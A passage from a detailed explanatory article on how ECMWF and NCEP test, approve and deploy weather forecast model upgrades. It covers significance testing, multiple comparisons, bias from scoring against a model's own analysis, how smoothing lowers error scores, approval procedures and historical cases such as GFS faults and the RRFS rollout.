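After a month, the improvement is indistinguishable from luck, and after six months it is only just statistically significant. An analyst who ignored the correlation would expect to need about 90 days of data, but the test actually needs about 165.

In Geer's data, pairing removed most of the correlation but not all of it. For forecasts made 12 hours apart, the correlation was 0.76 between raw errors and 0.15 between paired differences. For forecasts a day apart, pairing reduced it from 0.6 to 0.07. The remaining correlation still meant that ECMWF, with two forecasts a day, needed to widen its margins of error by 22%. One of its two main software packages made no correction, and the other's correction was too small on average.

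The simple formula also slightly overestimates n_eff here, because it assumes that each difference depends directly only on the one before. Geer needed a version in which each difference depends on the previous two. Estimating r afresh for each test is also unreliable when the tests are short. In Geer's simulations of 360 forecasts each, the calculated correction ranged from narrowing the margins slightly to widening them by 59%. Geer therefore recommended a fixed correction, calculated once from a very large sample.

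### How long the test has to be

Geer also measured how different two equally good models can look. One experiment removed a temperature-measuring instrument on one satellite and kept the six others of the same type. Another changed only how the computer split the work among its processors. This changed the order in which the computer added some numbers, which altered the rounding and soon the forecasts.

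Over the whole two and a half years, removing the instrument increased the five-day error by 0.18 metres, or about 0.5%, which was clearly significant. But the differences between individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.76 metres in the satellite experiment and 1.62 metres in the experiment that changed only the rounding, so nearly all the variation came from chaos.

Geer then split the period into 31 blocks of 60 forecasts, or about a month each. In nine of them, losing the instrument seemed to make no difference or to help. In one block, the change in rounding seemed to make forecasts 0.7 metres worse, almost four times the real effect of the missing instrument. Someone who had tested only that month, without checking for significance, could have concluded that the number of processors affects forecast quality.

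From this variation Geer calculated how much data a centre needs before a change in the five-day score becomes significant at 95%, with two forecasts a day:

| Change in score | Forecasts | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 29 | 14 |
| 1% | 108 | 54 |
| 0.5% | 424 | 212 |
| 0.25% | 1,690 | 845 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as much data. Small changes are worth detecting because most progress comes from them. When Geer was writing, dozens of separate contributions together improved ECMWF's scores by about 2% a year. Even a major new data assimilation method in the 1990s reduced five-day forecast errors by only 1% in the Northern Hemisphere, though by 5% in the Southern Hemisphere.

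Buizza and colleagues (2018), citing Geer, write that typical small changes, such as 0.5%, can need as much as six months of testing, and sometimes longer for a single region. This is close to the result of the invented example, but for partly different reasons. Geer's differences varied more, by over 4% of the average error, but were less correlated, and there were two forecasts a day instead of one. ECMWF's summer and winter tests last three months each and together provide about 360 forecasts. Geer thought these tests were probably still too short.

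Even with 424 forecasts, a centre has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.5%, because when the true effect lies exactly on the threshold, random variation will put the measured effect below it half the time. To detect such an improvement four times out of five, the centre would need about twice as many forecasts.

A weather centre therefore can't rely on the live parallel run alone to measure accuracy. If the variation is still what Geer found, a twelve-week run with two forecasts a day can establish a change in the five-day score of about 0.8% or more, while a four-week run can establish only changes of about 1.4% or more. Replays supply the additional forecasts needed to establish smaller changes. The main scorecard for Cycle 50r1 uses about 420 pairs of forecasts, almost exactly the number Geer's table gives for establishing a change of 0.5%.

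### False signals on a large card

A 5% risk of a false signal is tolerable for one test, but a scorecard contains many. Suppose a card has 300 cells, each an independent test at the 95% level, and the model has not changed. On average, 300 × 0.05 = 15 cells will still show a significant difference, some in each direction. At the 99.7% level, about one will. ECMWF's card for the new AIFS has 37 rows, 11 regions and 10 forecast days, so it can hold about 4,000 comparisons for each type of score.

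Statisticians deal with this by setting a stricter standard for each test. To keep the risk of even one false signal at 5% across N independent tests, the Šidák correction allows each test a risk of only

α = 1 − 0.95^(1/N)

For 300 tests, α is 0.00017, and a cell needs a t-value of about 3.8 instead of 2. This makes small but real changes harder to find. To detect a change of the same size, the centre would need more than three and a half times as many forecasts.

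The cells are far from independent, so a correction for every cell would be too severe. A model that forecasts the 500 hPa height better on day 5 will usually do so on day 6 as well, and its winds will probably be better too. The regions also overlap. On ECMWF's *49r1 HRES scorecard*, Europe has its own column but is also part of the northern region. Geer estimated that all the main scores outside the tropics from day 3 to day 10 amount to only about four independent tests, one per hemisphere for each half of that range. Four tests require a t-value of about 2.5 and about 60% more forecasts than a single test.

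Without correction, four tests carry a 19% risk of at least one false signal. If scientists try three versions of a change and keep the best, they run twelve tests, and the risk rises to 46%. Geer calls this "trawling" and recommends choosing the best version on other evidence first, then giving it one long test. Buizza and colleagues report that ECMWF widens the margins of error to allow for multiple comparisons when it judges a new cycle.

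Three or four good triangles in a row are less convincing than they look, because the same chance result may carry over from one forecast day to the next. Geer describes a set of experiments that ECMWF had to repeat because of a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. In the first set, the candidate had a significant effect on day 7 in the Northern Hemisphere, but in the repeat the effect appeared in the Southern Hemisphere instead.

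### Scoring against the candidate's own analysis

Scoring a forecast requires a reference that stands in for the true weather. An analysis is a convenient reference because it covers the whole globe, including the oceans, where there are few weather stations. But each suite produces its own analysis, so ECMWF may be scoring the candidate against a reference that the candidate helped to produce.

Suppose a short forecast gives 18 degrees for a place where a thermometer then reads 20. The analysis will be somewhere in between:

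analysis = forecast + w × (observation − forecast)

The weight w is how much the system relies on the observation. If the incumbent uses w = 0.5, its analysis is 19 degrees, and its forecast seems to have been wrong by 1 degree. If the candidate makes better use of the observation, with w = 0.75, its analysis is 19.5 degrees. That is closer to the thermometer, but the same forecast now seems to have been wrong by 1.5 degrees. A system that ignored observations would have an apparent error of zero.

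An upgrade that changes how the system weighs observations can therefore look better or worse than it is. Buizza and colleagues warn that the effect can be large in the first couple of days of the forecast and last longer in the tropics. It fades as real forecast errors grow. Geer repeated the whole study with a different analysis as the reference, and the results were nearly identical except in the first two days.

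The two scorecards that ECMWF produced for the new AIFS in May 2026 show how the choice of reference affects what a scorecard measures. Both cover January to March 2026. For one, ECMWF started each version from its own suite's analyses and scored it against them. This is close to what users would experience on the day of the switch, but a difference in scores could come from the model, the starting point or the reference. For the other, ECMWF started both versions from the Cycle 50r1 analyses and scored both against them, so that only the model differed. That comparison isn't entirely neutral, since ECMWF had adapted only the new version to those analyses.

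Observations provide a more independent check, and most ECMWF cards include a block of scores against them. But observations have gaps, since weather stations and balloon launches are concentrated in populated areas on land. In tests of Cycle 45r1, ECMWF's staff got seemingly contradictory results when they checked wave forecasts against buoys and against satellites, because of where the buoys were.

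A correct observation can also measure something different from what the model forecasts. A wind gauge measures one spot, while the model gives an average over a grid box several kilometres wide. Readings at single spots vary more than averages do, so an ensemble with too much spread may fit them better than a realistic one. This affected Cycle 50r1, which deliberately reduced the spread of its near-surface winds. Its CRPS for wind and rainfall was up to 3% worse than the incumbent's. When Polichtchouk and colleagues allowed for this mismatch, the difference for wind almost disappeared and the difference for rainfall halved. They attribute the rest to a real but slight shift in the candidate's rainfall amounts.

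### How smoothing lowers the error

A model can reduce its RMSE by smoothing its forecasts. Suppose a thunderstorm drops 20 mm of rain on one of ten towns and the others stay dry. A detailed forecast predicts the 20 mm but places it in the neighbouring town. It is wrong by 20 mm in both towns, so its RMSE is 8.9 mm. A forecast of no rain anywhere has an RMSE of 6.3 mm. A forecast of 2 mm in every town has the lowest RMSE, 6.0 mm, although it doesn't show a storm.

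CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, likewise says in its guide to checking forecasts that a forecast with storms in slightly the wrong places would score poorly on most standard measures, yet could be very valuable to someone writing a public forecast.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Meteorologists use the word activity for how strongly a field, such as pressure or temperature, departs from normal. Call the activity of the real weather A and that of the forecast B, and let ρ be the anomaly correlation. If the forecast has no overall bias,

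RMSE² = A² + B² − 2ρAB

This is smallest when B = ρA. A forecast for late in the range might have a correlation of 0.6. If its anomalies are as large as those of the real weather, its RMSE is 0.89A. If the developers shrink all its anomalies to 60% of that size, the RMSE falls to 0.80A, an improvement of about 10%, though the forecast contains no new information.

The anomaly correlation doesn't change when all the anomalies shrink by the same proportion, so it gives some protection against this. But the correlation can still rise if a model removes only the small details it tends to misplace. ECMWF's scorecards therefore often include a column for activity. If error and activity have both fallen, part of the gain may come from smoothing.

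Conversely, a model that was too bland may get a worse RMSE when its developers make it more realistic. Buizza and colleagues see this as a reason not to reject a change on RMSE alone, and they want the model's activity to stay close to that of the analysis throughout the forecast.

An ensemble's average can legitimately be smoother than its individual forecasts, because those forecasts may put the same storm in different places. The individual forecasts should still contain realistic storms.

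### Rare events

The weather that matters most to users is often too rare to test in a single run, just as a 30-day stability run can miss a rare fault. Testing across the whole world captures more storms, but still few of the worst ones, and neighbouring places hit by the same storm don't count as separate tests.

Suppose analysts only record which model forecast each cyclone's track better. If the models are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning each time. The chance that one of them wins five out of five is 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. To reach significance, the candidate would have to win six out of six, or eight out of nine if it lost once.

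ECMWF gets more cases from its reforecasts of past years. It also examines similar but less extreme storms, and combines the statistics with close study of individual events. Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. Including milder storms enlarges the sample but may make it less informative about the worst ones.

The test sample has to include both the days when an extreme event occurred and the days when a model predicted one that didn't happen. Testing only the days when one occurred would reward models for predicting extreme events too often, since a model that predicted a hurricane every day would never miss one.

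### One table or one number

Some organisations combine a scorecard's results into a single index, because thousands of separate cells don't show which model is better overall. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, did this with its Global NWP (numerical weather prediction) Index. Its *Global NWP Index documentation* (2010) explains the calculation.

Each component compares the forecast with persistence, the assumption that the weather will stay as it is now:

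skill = 1 − (RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of persistence)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than persistence scores 0. The Met Office then took a weighted average of the components. Added up over all forecast ranges, from one to five days, the weights were:

| Variable | Northern Hemisphere | Tropics | Southern Hemisphere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sea-level pressure | 32 | 0 | 16 |
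| 500 hPa height | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 850 hPa wind | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 250 hPa wind | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 56 | 16 | 28 |

Forecasts for one day ahead had 53 of the 100 points. The Met Office averaged the result over 36 months and scaled it so that the value for March 2000 was 100.

With an index like this, the organisation has to declare its priorities before it sees the results, so nobody can pick out the favourable cells afterwards. The Met Office described its weights as "reflecting the agreed mission". If the index is the only thing being tested, there is also no problem of multiple comparisons.

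The weakness of an index is that it doesn't measure changes in the variables it leaves out. Cycle 50r1 improved forecasts of tropical winds at 850 and 250 hPa by up to 7%. It also worsened forecasts of humidity at 250 hPa by about 2%, the height of the 50 hPa level by up to 15%, and near-surface temperature in the tropics by 1 to 2%. The 2010 version of the Met Office's index would have included the improvement in winds but none of the three losses.

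Different weights can also favour different models. The US Air Force uses an index that combines scores for a baseline and an alternative version of a model. According to DTC's *General Operations (GO) Index Description*, this index gives surface wind twice the weight of wind at 250 hPa and includes several measures of humidity. The Met Office's index contained neither surface wind nor humidity. The two indices could therefore rank the same two models differently, even if both were calculated correctly.

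ECMWF chose to judge each candidate on the full scorecard rather than a single weighted number, and its managers decide which losses they can accept. Buizza and colleagues say a single number can sometimes be useful, but warn that it can distort priorities and hide the complexity of a change. ECMWF does follow a few "headline scores" from year to year, such as how many days ahead the ensemble's temperature forecasts stay above a fixed level of skill.

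ECMWF can keep the card even though an index has a statistical advantage. Geer suggests choosing a small set of scores in advance, enough to cover the four or so independent tests, and applying the strictest statistics to those. Scientists can then use the remaining cells to look for faults, which they investigate separately before drawing any conclusion.

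## Who approves the new model and how the switch is made

A large scorecard will almost always show the new model doing worse on some measures, and ECMWF sets no pass mark. Buizza and colleagues wrote in 2018 that accepting a change "will always be a judgement call". ECMWF and NCEP both have clear rules about who makes that judgement, but their rules about how to make it are looser.

### ECMWF's working group and directors

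At ECMWF, an Implementation Working Group manages each upgrade, starting about two months before scientists merge their changes. When Buizza and colleagues described the group in 2017, its two chairs were a lead scientist from the Research Department and the head of production from the Forecast Department, so people who develop improvements shared the lead with people who have to keep the forecasts running. The group meets about once a month at first and more often as the switch approaches. More staff join when it assesses the complete candidate.

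The group chooses which changes enter the candidate, and at the end it advises the directors whether and when to promote the candidate. It has the results of the Forecast Department's independent evaluation and analysts' daily reports on where the candidate does better or worse during the parallel run.

In the 2017 account, the directors decide whether to approve the new model. Buizza and colleagues wrote a year later that the Forecast Department decides. In either case, the Research Department cannot promote its own candidate alone.

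### NCEP's two approvals

NCEP's Director approves an upgrade twice, once for the science and once for the technology. After the science evaluation, the lead developer briefs a Change Control Board made up of the director and managers of the developers' own organisation, which for the GFS is EMC. If that director agrees, the developer gives the NCEP Director a science briefing. Forecasters and other users who tested the candidate present their own evaluations at this briefing, so the NCEP Director does not have to rely on the developers' summary.

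The Director's first approval lets the developers hand the code to NCO. After the 30-day stability run, NCO gives the Director a technical briefing. If the Director approves again, NCO promotes the candidate about a week later.

Purely technical upgrades that leave the forecasts unchanged can skip the science review. Under NCEP's 2018 rules, only the Director's office can grant this exemption, not the developers.

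These job titles may be out of date. According to the National Weather Service's *NWS Office of Modeling and Development*, EMC is moving into a new office of that name. The head of NCEP issued the upgrade notices in 2019 and 2021, but the director of NWS Central Operations now issues them.

### Why a candidate with some worse scores can pass

ECMWF accepts a candidate for improving the forecasts, making the simulated Earth system more realistic, or adding useful products. A candidate can therefore pass with little or no overall improvement in its scores if it has features that may lead to better forecasts later.

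NCEP also accepts mixed results. In 2019 it replaced the GFS's dynamical core, the part of the model that calculates how air moves. Its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had compared the old and new versions in real time for a year and on another three years of past weather. *NOAA upgrades the U.S. global weather forecast model* (NOAA Headquarters, 2019) described the new version as "equal to or better than the current global model in many measures", so it may have been worse on others.

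Buizza and colleagues argue that development would stagnate if every score had to improve, mainly because a forecast model contains errors that cancel each other out. Suppose a model has too little cloud, which makes afternoons one degree too warm, and soil that stays too wet, which makes them one degree too cool. Together, these errors leave its temperature forecasts correct. If scientists correct the cloud, the forecasts become one degree too cool until someone also corrects the soil. A rule against any score getting worse would block the cloud correction. ECMWF could hold that correction back and introduce both together, but only if somebody knew where the second error was.

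Another reason is that a large scorecard produces false signals. Across 40 independent tests at the 95% level, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent has a 64% chance of at least one false loss. A gate that allowed no significant losses would therefore reject most such candidates.

### What stops the losses from adding up

These arguments justify accepting a loss, but ECMWF may not recover it later. The scorecard compares each candidate only with the model it would replace. If ten successive upgrades each raised an error score by 0.5%, which is too little for a twelve-week parallel run to confirm, the error would grow by about 5% in total.

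ECMWF's main protection is to follow its scores over many cycles. Raw scores can mislead, because some years are easier to forecast than others. ECMWF therefore also makes forecasts with the fixed system behind ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather, and uses them as a yardstick. For rainfall, ECMWF measures how many days ahead each system's forecasts stay above a set level of skill, and subtracts the ERA5 figure from the operational one. These figures are invented:

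| | Operational forecast | ERA5 forecast | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 4.8 days | 4.0 days | 0.8 days |
| Year 2 | 4.9 days | 4.3 days | 0.6 days |

The operational forecast has lost 0.2 days relative to the fixed system. It seems to have improved only because the weather was easier to predict in the second year. ECMWF averages this measure over 12 months, so an upgrade takes a year to have its full effect on the chart. The comparison can reveal a gradual decline, but it takes time to do so.

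Staff also review each season's forecasts at quarterly meetings, record what needs to be done, and add unsolved problems to the public list of known faults. Some problems get their own project. In 2018, one group was studying errors in near-surface weather and another was working on longstanding errors in the middle atmosphere. ECMWF reports its headline scores to outside advisory committees every year.

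Among the headline scores, the ensemble's forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa gained about two days of useful range per decade, so any losses along the way were smaller than the gains. The record is less reassuring for variables that get less attention. Eight years after ECMWF had a task force on the middle atmosphere, Cycle 50r1 still worsened forecasts of the height of the 50 hPa level in the stratosphere.

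Buizza and colleagues don't describe a cap on accumulated losses or a deadline for repairing them. ECMWF can see a decline in the scores it tracks, but whether anyone reverses it depends on the priorities of its managers and scientists. A firmer rule would reject any candidate that performed worse than a fixed older version by more than a set amount.

### Late forecasts and computing limits

A candidate model can be scientifically better but deliver its products too late to be useful. At NCEP, any upgrade that would deliver products more than five minutes later than the incumbent needs the Director's approval. Developers must raise any expected delay with the control board and at the science briefing. NCO then measures delivery times itself, because the developers' computers are often overloaded and give unreliable timings.

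Small delays matter partly because other models need the data before they can run. When NCEP upgraded the GFS to version 16 in 2021, the National Weather Service (2021) warned that models that start from GFS data would also run late. The five-minute rule allows such delays only if a senior person accepts them.

ECMWF aims for no delay, and its working group considers possible delays early. In April 2017 the group discussed connecting the high-resolution forecast to an ocean model, which tests had shown improved the forecasts but needed more computing. The group asked for a more exact estimate of the extra computing and for ways to reduce computing elsewhere, such as in the software that reads and writes data. The ocean connection became part of Cycle 45r1 in June 2018. ECMWF also has to be able to finish its forecasts on time if one of its two computer clusters fails, so it can't rely on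 both to run a more demanding model.

At NCEP, an upgrade that needs at least three times as much computing as the model it would replace also needs approval from the committee that allocates supercomputer time.

### Notice and the day of the switch

ECMWF usually tells users the date of a switch at least four weeks ahead, or three months ahead for a major change such as a finer grid. It often gives more notice than this. ECMWF (2017) announced Cycle 43r3, which contained only meteorological changes, on 24 May and put it into operation on 11 July, nearly seven weeks later.

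NCEP consults the public before it decides. About six months before the planned switch, it publishes a statement and gives users 30 days to comment, a period that must end before the science briefing. Once the Director has approved the science, the National Weather Service issues a formal change notice, at least 30 days before the switch if the upgrade changes or removes any output. The National Weather Service's *Changes to NCEP Models and Implementation Dates to NOAAPORT* gives July 2018 as the comment deadline for the GFS's new core. The agency's formal notice, *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to V15.1* (2019), followed on 7 May 2019, five weeks before the switch on 12 June.

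At ECMWF, the switch is largely a change of labels because the e-suite is already running in real time. Staff turn off the old o-suite and make the e-suite the new one. In May 2026, the last medium-range forecast from Cycle 49r1 started at 00 UTC and the first from Cycle 50r1 at 06 UTC. ECMWF scheduled the new cycle's first reforecasts for a few days later.

NCEP's last check before the switch is of the weather, and its *Model Implementation Process* assigns this to the senior duty meteorologist. If the planned date is a Critical Weather Day, NCO waits for the next weekday without significant weather. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to v16* (2021) told users that a Critical Weather Day had delayed the switch to version 16 of the GFS until 22 March 2021. The rule spares forecasters from getting used to a new model during dangerous weather, when a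 technical failure would also do the most harm.

### Keeping the old model running

NCEP kept the old GFS running for more than three months after the 2019 upgrade, until the end of September. Forecasters no longer used it operationally, but users could still get its data and compare the two versions, so the old model in effect became the shadow. Running the old model after the switch can reveal differences that the parallel run was too short to show, or that only appear once everyone depends on the new model.

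NCEP has sometimes kept an old model for much longer. It introduced the second version of its Climate Forecast System, which makes forecasts months ahead, in March 2011 and removed the first in September 2012.

But an overlap requires computing power for both models, and neither centre normally provides for it. ECMWF usually turns off the old cycle on the day of the switch. NCEP's plan for replacing several regional models in October 2026 had no overlap either. The National Weather Service gave users a parallel feed from 11 August, but scheduled the old models to be retired on the day of the switch (*Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)*, 2026).

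### Urgent fixes

NCEP can make urgent changes before the next upgrade through a faster route it calls an "accelerated implementation". This route is for three kinds of emergency: a failure of a production system, a change in incoming data that could cause a failure or degrade products, and an order from senior management.

If a production job fails, NCO first runs it again. If it fails at the same point, NCO calls the developers, who supply a fix or a temporary way to finish the forecast. NCO saves the files from the failed run so that the developers can find a permanent solution later. For other urgent changes, the developers contact NCO's managers and supply the new code with a note explaining why it is needed. They also draft a public notice if users need a warning. NCEP's description of this route includes no science evaluation, public comment period or 30-day stability run.

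On 15 June 2026, NCEP corrected its Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), the ensemble counterpart of the GFS. Some of its solar radiation values were negative, which is physically impossible, and NCEP reduced the problem by storing the values with six significant digits instead of three. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026) appeared at 15:55 UTC and applied from that day's 12 UTC run, so users had practically no warning. The version number also suggests a lighter process, because its final number is 20, and under NCEP's 2018 rules, code that has gone through a formal control-board evaluation arrives at NCO with a final number of 0.

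ECMWF makes an urgent change if a fault is severe and can be fixed quickly, for example by correcting an obvious coding mistake. An urgent change skips most of the stages and the usual notice, but staff still compare the corrected version with the current one on a number of cases. They put the correction into use if the forecasts improve. If the results are mixed, it has to wait for a later cycle.

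A shorter test is easier to justify for a small correction than for a full upgrade because fewer things can go wrong, but shortening the test is still a risk.

### Going back

There is no known case of ECMWF or NCEP returning to the previous version of a whole model after a full upgrade. The National Weather Service's list of changes since 2006 includes bug fixes, postponements, a pause in the GFS upgrade in February 2019 and an aerosol-model upgrade cancelled in 2016, but no such return. One may still have happened, because the list is mainly a schedule of planned changes and might omit a brief return, and ECMWF may have had cases that it did not publicise.

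The known repairs have been narrower than rolling back a whole upgrade. For example, when ECMWF found the cold bubbles in Cycle 46r1, it reversed the one change that caused them and kept the rest.

NCEP has practised switching back during a move to new computers. The National Weather Service (2022) scheduled two 24-hour tests for June 2022 in which the new supercomputer would run live production, with a planned return to the existing arrangements after each. Neither return involved reversing a model upgrade.

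Reversing an upgrade would be harder. Once ECMWF turns off the old suite, that suite's analysis stops taking in new observations, and staff would have to run it through the missing days before it could produce a current forecast. Users who had changed their software for the new files would have to change it back. If ECMWF reversed Cycle 50r1, it might also have to reverse the new AIFS, which starts from that cycle's analyses. During its 2019 overlap, NCEP would have had no missing days to run because the old GFS was still running, but users would still have had to adapt a second time.

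## How the procedure developed, and what it has caught and missed

NCEP and ECMWF have lengthened and reorganised their tests over the past 25 years, sometimes after a fault reached users. The Environmental Modeling Center's *List of GFS Implementations* covers changes to NCEP's global models since 1980, and detailed records of individual parallel runs go back to at least 1999.

### One season at a time

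In the early 2000s, NCEP usually ran one or two global tests at a time, in slots labelled PRX and PRY. When one change moved into operations, staff put the next into the slot, so the season in which they tested a change depended on when its turn came. They tested a new calculation of heat radiation from March to July 2003, and a new treatment of how mountains block the wind from November 2003 to February 2004. Some larger changes got more time. A finer grid ran beside the operational model for more than nine months before replacing it in October 2002.

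Even the shorter tests stopped some changes. In the spring of 2000, NCEP tested a set of changes for eleven weeks, then dropped all but one because the results were mixed. The one it promoted was a method for positioning tropical storms correctly at the start of a forecast. A test of another set that June lasted only four weeks. In 2001, three weeks of tests with wind measurements from the QuikSCAT satellite showed that staff needed to reconsider which measurements to use, and NCEP did not start using the data until January 2002.

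### Faults that appeared in summer

In July 2010 NCEP reduced the spacing of the GFS's grid points from 35 km to 27 km and changed much of the model's physics. The Environmental Modeling Center's *Global Forecast System* lists four faults that this upgrade introduced. In its forecasts, the model made the air near the ground over land too warm, the stratosphere too cold and stratospheric winds too weak, and it miscalculated one rainfall total eight days ahead. NCEP corrected the faults in May 2011, more than nine months later.

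Caribbean forecasters had a different complaint about the same upgrade. To reduce wind errors, the developers had greatly increased background mixing, which evens out differences in wind. According to *Reducing systematic errors in GFS sensible weather forecasts*, by Dorian, Ek and colleagues, this weakened the bursts of trade wind that the model had previously represented well, and the model's weaker low-level winds were a potential hazard to aviation. Error scores can reward this kind of smoothing, so identifying the problem required people who knew the local weather.

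In mid-June 2012, users told NCEP that the GFS's late-afternoon forecasts were too cool and damp over the central United States, which was in drought. By the end of the month, scientists had traced the error to a single look-up table that controls how much water plants release into the air, based on vegetation type and root depth. Its values let the model's plants draw too much water from deep in the soil, and the evaporation cooled and moistened the air above.

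The Environmental Modeling Center doesn't say when the faulty values entered the model or in which seasons anyone had tested them. NCEP had upgraded the GFS on 22 May, only weeks before the complaints, but the changes to the forecast model itself altered results only by rounding differences. So the faulty values were probably in the model already, and the drought made their effect obvious.

EMC tested the correction on forecasts from early June to late August, and on a replay of about six weeks from the previous January and February. In summer, the correction greatly reduced the error and improved rainfall forecasts for the first three days. In winter, when the sun is weak, it made almost no difference. A parallel run held only in winter would therefore have been unlikely to expose the original fault.

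NCEP promoted the correction on 5 September, about ten weeks after finding the cause. EMC said it had needed the time to make sure the new values didn't damage other forecasts, such as hurricane tracks. The precaution was reasonable for a change to a global model, but because the gate delays repairs as well as faults, users had to work with a known fault for the rest of the summer.

Three years later the GFS had the opposite problem. An upgrade in January 2015 introduced new figures for normal soil moisture at each time of year, and the model then produced too little evaporation. That summer, many local forecast offices complained that its forecasts were too warm and dry, particularly over the Great Plains. Because NCEP had made the switch in winter, users didn't notice the fault for months.

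The dryness also affected storm forecasts, because moist air near the ground supplies much of a thunderstorm's energy. Dorian and colleagues cite Lamont, Oklahoma, on 13 July 2015, when a weather balloon measured about 6,000 joules of available energy per kilogram of air. The operational GFS had forecast about 2,600. A test version with corrected settings forecast about 3,800, still far too low. NCEP put the correction into operation in May 2016, sixteen months after the upgrade that had caused the problem. Dorian and colleagues call this succession of repairs "whack-a-mole".

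### Three years of test forecasts

NCEP evaluated its 2016 upgrade of the GFS much more thoroughly. *GDAS/GFS V13.0.0 Upgrades for 2016* (Tallapragada, 2016) describes a new strategy in which forecasters would judge the candidate before the final 30-day run, which NCO would use only for technical checks. NCEP's 2018 rules, EE2, divide the work the same way.

The main scorecard covered 34 months. EMC and NCO ran the candidate through the summers of 2013, 2014 and 2015 and the two winters between them. They added 15 days around Hurricane Sandy in 2012. A live run started in July 2015. Local and national forecast offices also proposed events for EMC to study.

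The candidate improved forecasts of the large-scale weather pattern and of rainfall between 2 and 25 mm a day, but it was worse at predicting whether it would rain and at forecasting the upper stratosphere. The correction for the Great Plains reduced the summer error there but caused some losses in spring and autumn, and EMC left part of that problem for the next upgrade.

The cases from forecast offices were less informative than the scorecard. EMC judged the candidate better in six of the nine and the incumbent better in the other three. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

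NCEP also asked its specialist centres and regional offices for recommendations, and did so again for the 2017 upgrade. The table gives a selection.

| Reviewer | 2016 candidate | 2017 candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central Region | In favour, with reservations: little improvement | In favour: no significant gains or losses |
| Storm Prediction Center | In favour: better in the warm season | In favour: slightly better near-surface moisture |
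| Climate Prediction Center | In favour, despite large errors in the upper stratosphere | In favour: better in the stratosphere |
| National Hurricane Center | Neither for nor against: tests of hurricane models incomplete | Against: 9–10% less skill in Atlantic storm tracks two to three days ahead |

In 2016 the National Hurricane Center found that the candidate mostly improved storm forecasts, but the center did not know how the change would affect the separate hurricane models that use GFS data. NCEP promoted the candidate on 11 May 2016, twelve weeks later than first planned. Most of the delay probably came before the evaluation, because the developers froze the code ten weeks late.

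The 2017 result was more serious because hurricane tracks are among the most important things the GFS forecasts. Twelve reviewers supported the candidate and only the Hurricane Center opposed it. The Hurricane Center had no veto, and NCEP promoted the candidate that July. The evaluation had shown that forecasts would get worse for one group of users, but NCEP's managers accepted this in return for gains elsewhere.

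### ECMWF delays Cycle 43r3

ECMWF was reviewing its own process at about the same time. In 2016 it started a project across its departments to make upgrades more efficient, and Buizza and colleagues describe some early results. ECMWF adopted the standard low-resolution tests that it now uses for most research, and set clearer rules for combining changes. Starting with Cycle 43r3, it also kept a central database of each code change and the tests run on it. The project recommended running more quick technical tests early, with clear criteria for passing.

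Cycle 43r3 showed why early tests matter. ECMWF planned to promote it on 14 April 2017, but researchers testing the complete candidate in December 2016 and January 2017 found problems. They had to revise already merged changes and run more experiments. ECMWF promoted the cycle on 11 July.

Buizza and colleagues took this as a sign that the process was working, because the researchers had found and fixed the problems before users received the new forecasts. But the fixes came before the live parallel run began, so the case is evidence for staged testing, not for shadow running. Buizza and colleagues don't describe the faults, so it is hard to judge how much harm the delay prevented.

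Other faults got through. Staff sometimes found errors in specialised products, including some for high-impact weather, only after promotion. Researchers had not been testing these products, so running the same tests for longer would not have caught these errors.

### The GFS gets a new core

When NCEP replaced the dynamical core of the GFS in 2019, it kept most of the old physics. The National Weather Service's *NGGPS is evolving into a Unified Forecast System (UFS)* explains that this was to confirm that the new core could do the old one's job. It also made the results easier to interpret, because the core was one of only a few major differences between the two versions. More advanced physics and a finer grid were to follow in 2020.

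The Environmental Modeling Center lists hurricane intensity and the time of day when rain falls over the United States among the forecasts that were as good as before or better.

The preliminary timetable had the new GFS replacing the old one at the end of 2018, but NCEP paused the upgrade in February 2019 and made the switch on 12 June. Neither the timetable nor EMC's description of the upgrade gives a reason for the delay or records any objections from evaluators. The parallel run may have revealed something that caused the delay, but there is too little evidence to count this as a fault the gate caught.

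### The Rapid Refresh Forecast System

The most recent case is better documented. The National Weather Service put the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) into operation on 3 November 2026 (NOAA, 2026). This regional model covers North America with grid points 3 km apart and starts a new forecast every hour. The RRFS and its ensemble, the REFS, replaced four older systems, including the NAM regional model and the HREF ensemble.

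Forecasters had been comparing the RRFS with operational models since at least 2022. They did much of this at the Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters and researchers try out new models together each spring. In the 2022 experiment, participants found that the RRFS and its ensemble forecast severe weather about as well as the operational systems did (Vancil and Jirak, 2023).

The results a year later were less favourable. Participants rated simulated radar images without knowing which model had produced them, which reduced the risk that they would favour the model they knew. Jirak (2023) reports that they rated images from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), an older hourly model, significantly higher than those from the RRFS. According to *Data Assimilation System Testing and Development for Rapid Refresh Forecast System*, the RRFS made storms too intense and too widespread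 in that year's experiment, especially in the first hours of afternoon forecasts.

The National Weather Service originally intended the RRFS to replace the HRRR as well. It dropped that plan in 2023, according to Pyle's *RRFS/REFS Webinar* (2026), and might now retire the HRRR in 2028. Pyle doesn't explain the decision, but the poor ratings may have contributed.

In a 2024 experiment on forecasting heavy rain, researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either the new ensemble or the old one, as the Weather Prediction Center's *2024 FFaIR Final Report* describes. This design can test the forecasts that people make with the model's help, while a normal parallel run tests only the model's own forecasts.

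The official evaluation, which the Environmental Modeling Center's *RRFS/REFS v1.0 Official Evaluation* (2025) sets out, lasted eleven weeks, from 14 April to 30 June 2025. EMC also provided replays of past cases. The evaluators found the RRFS comparable to the operational models for most variables, and skilful at predicting when and where some dangerous storms would form. They also found several faults:

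- The air near the ground was often too moist, especially in the western United States.
- Storms sometimes formed too early or became too intense, and forecasts of heavy rain were too high.
- The model predicted too much low cloud and poor visibility.
- The ensemble's forecasts for many variables were too close together, so they understated the uncertainty.
- The Great Salt Lake and other western lakes were larger in the model than in reality.

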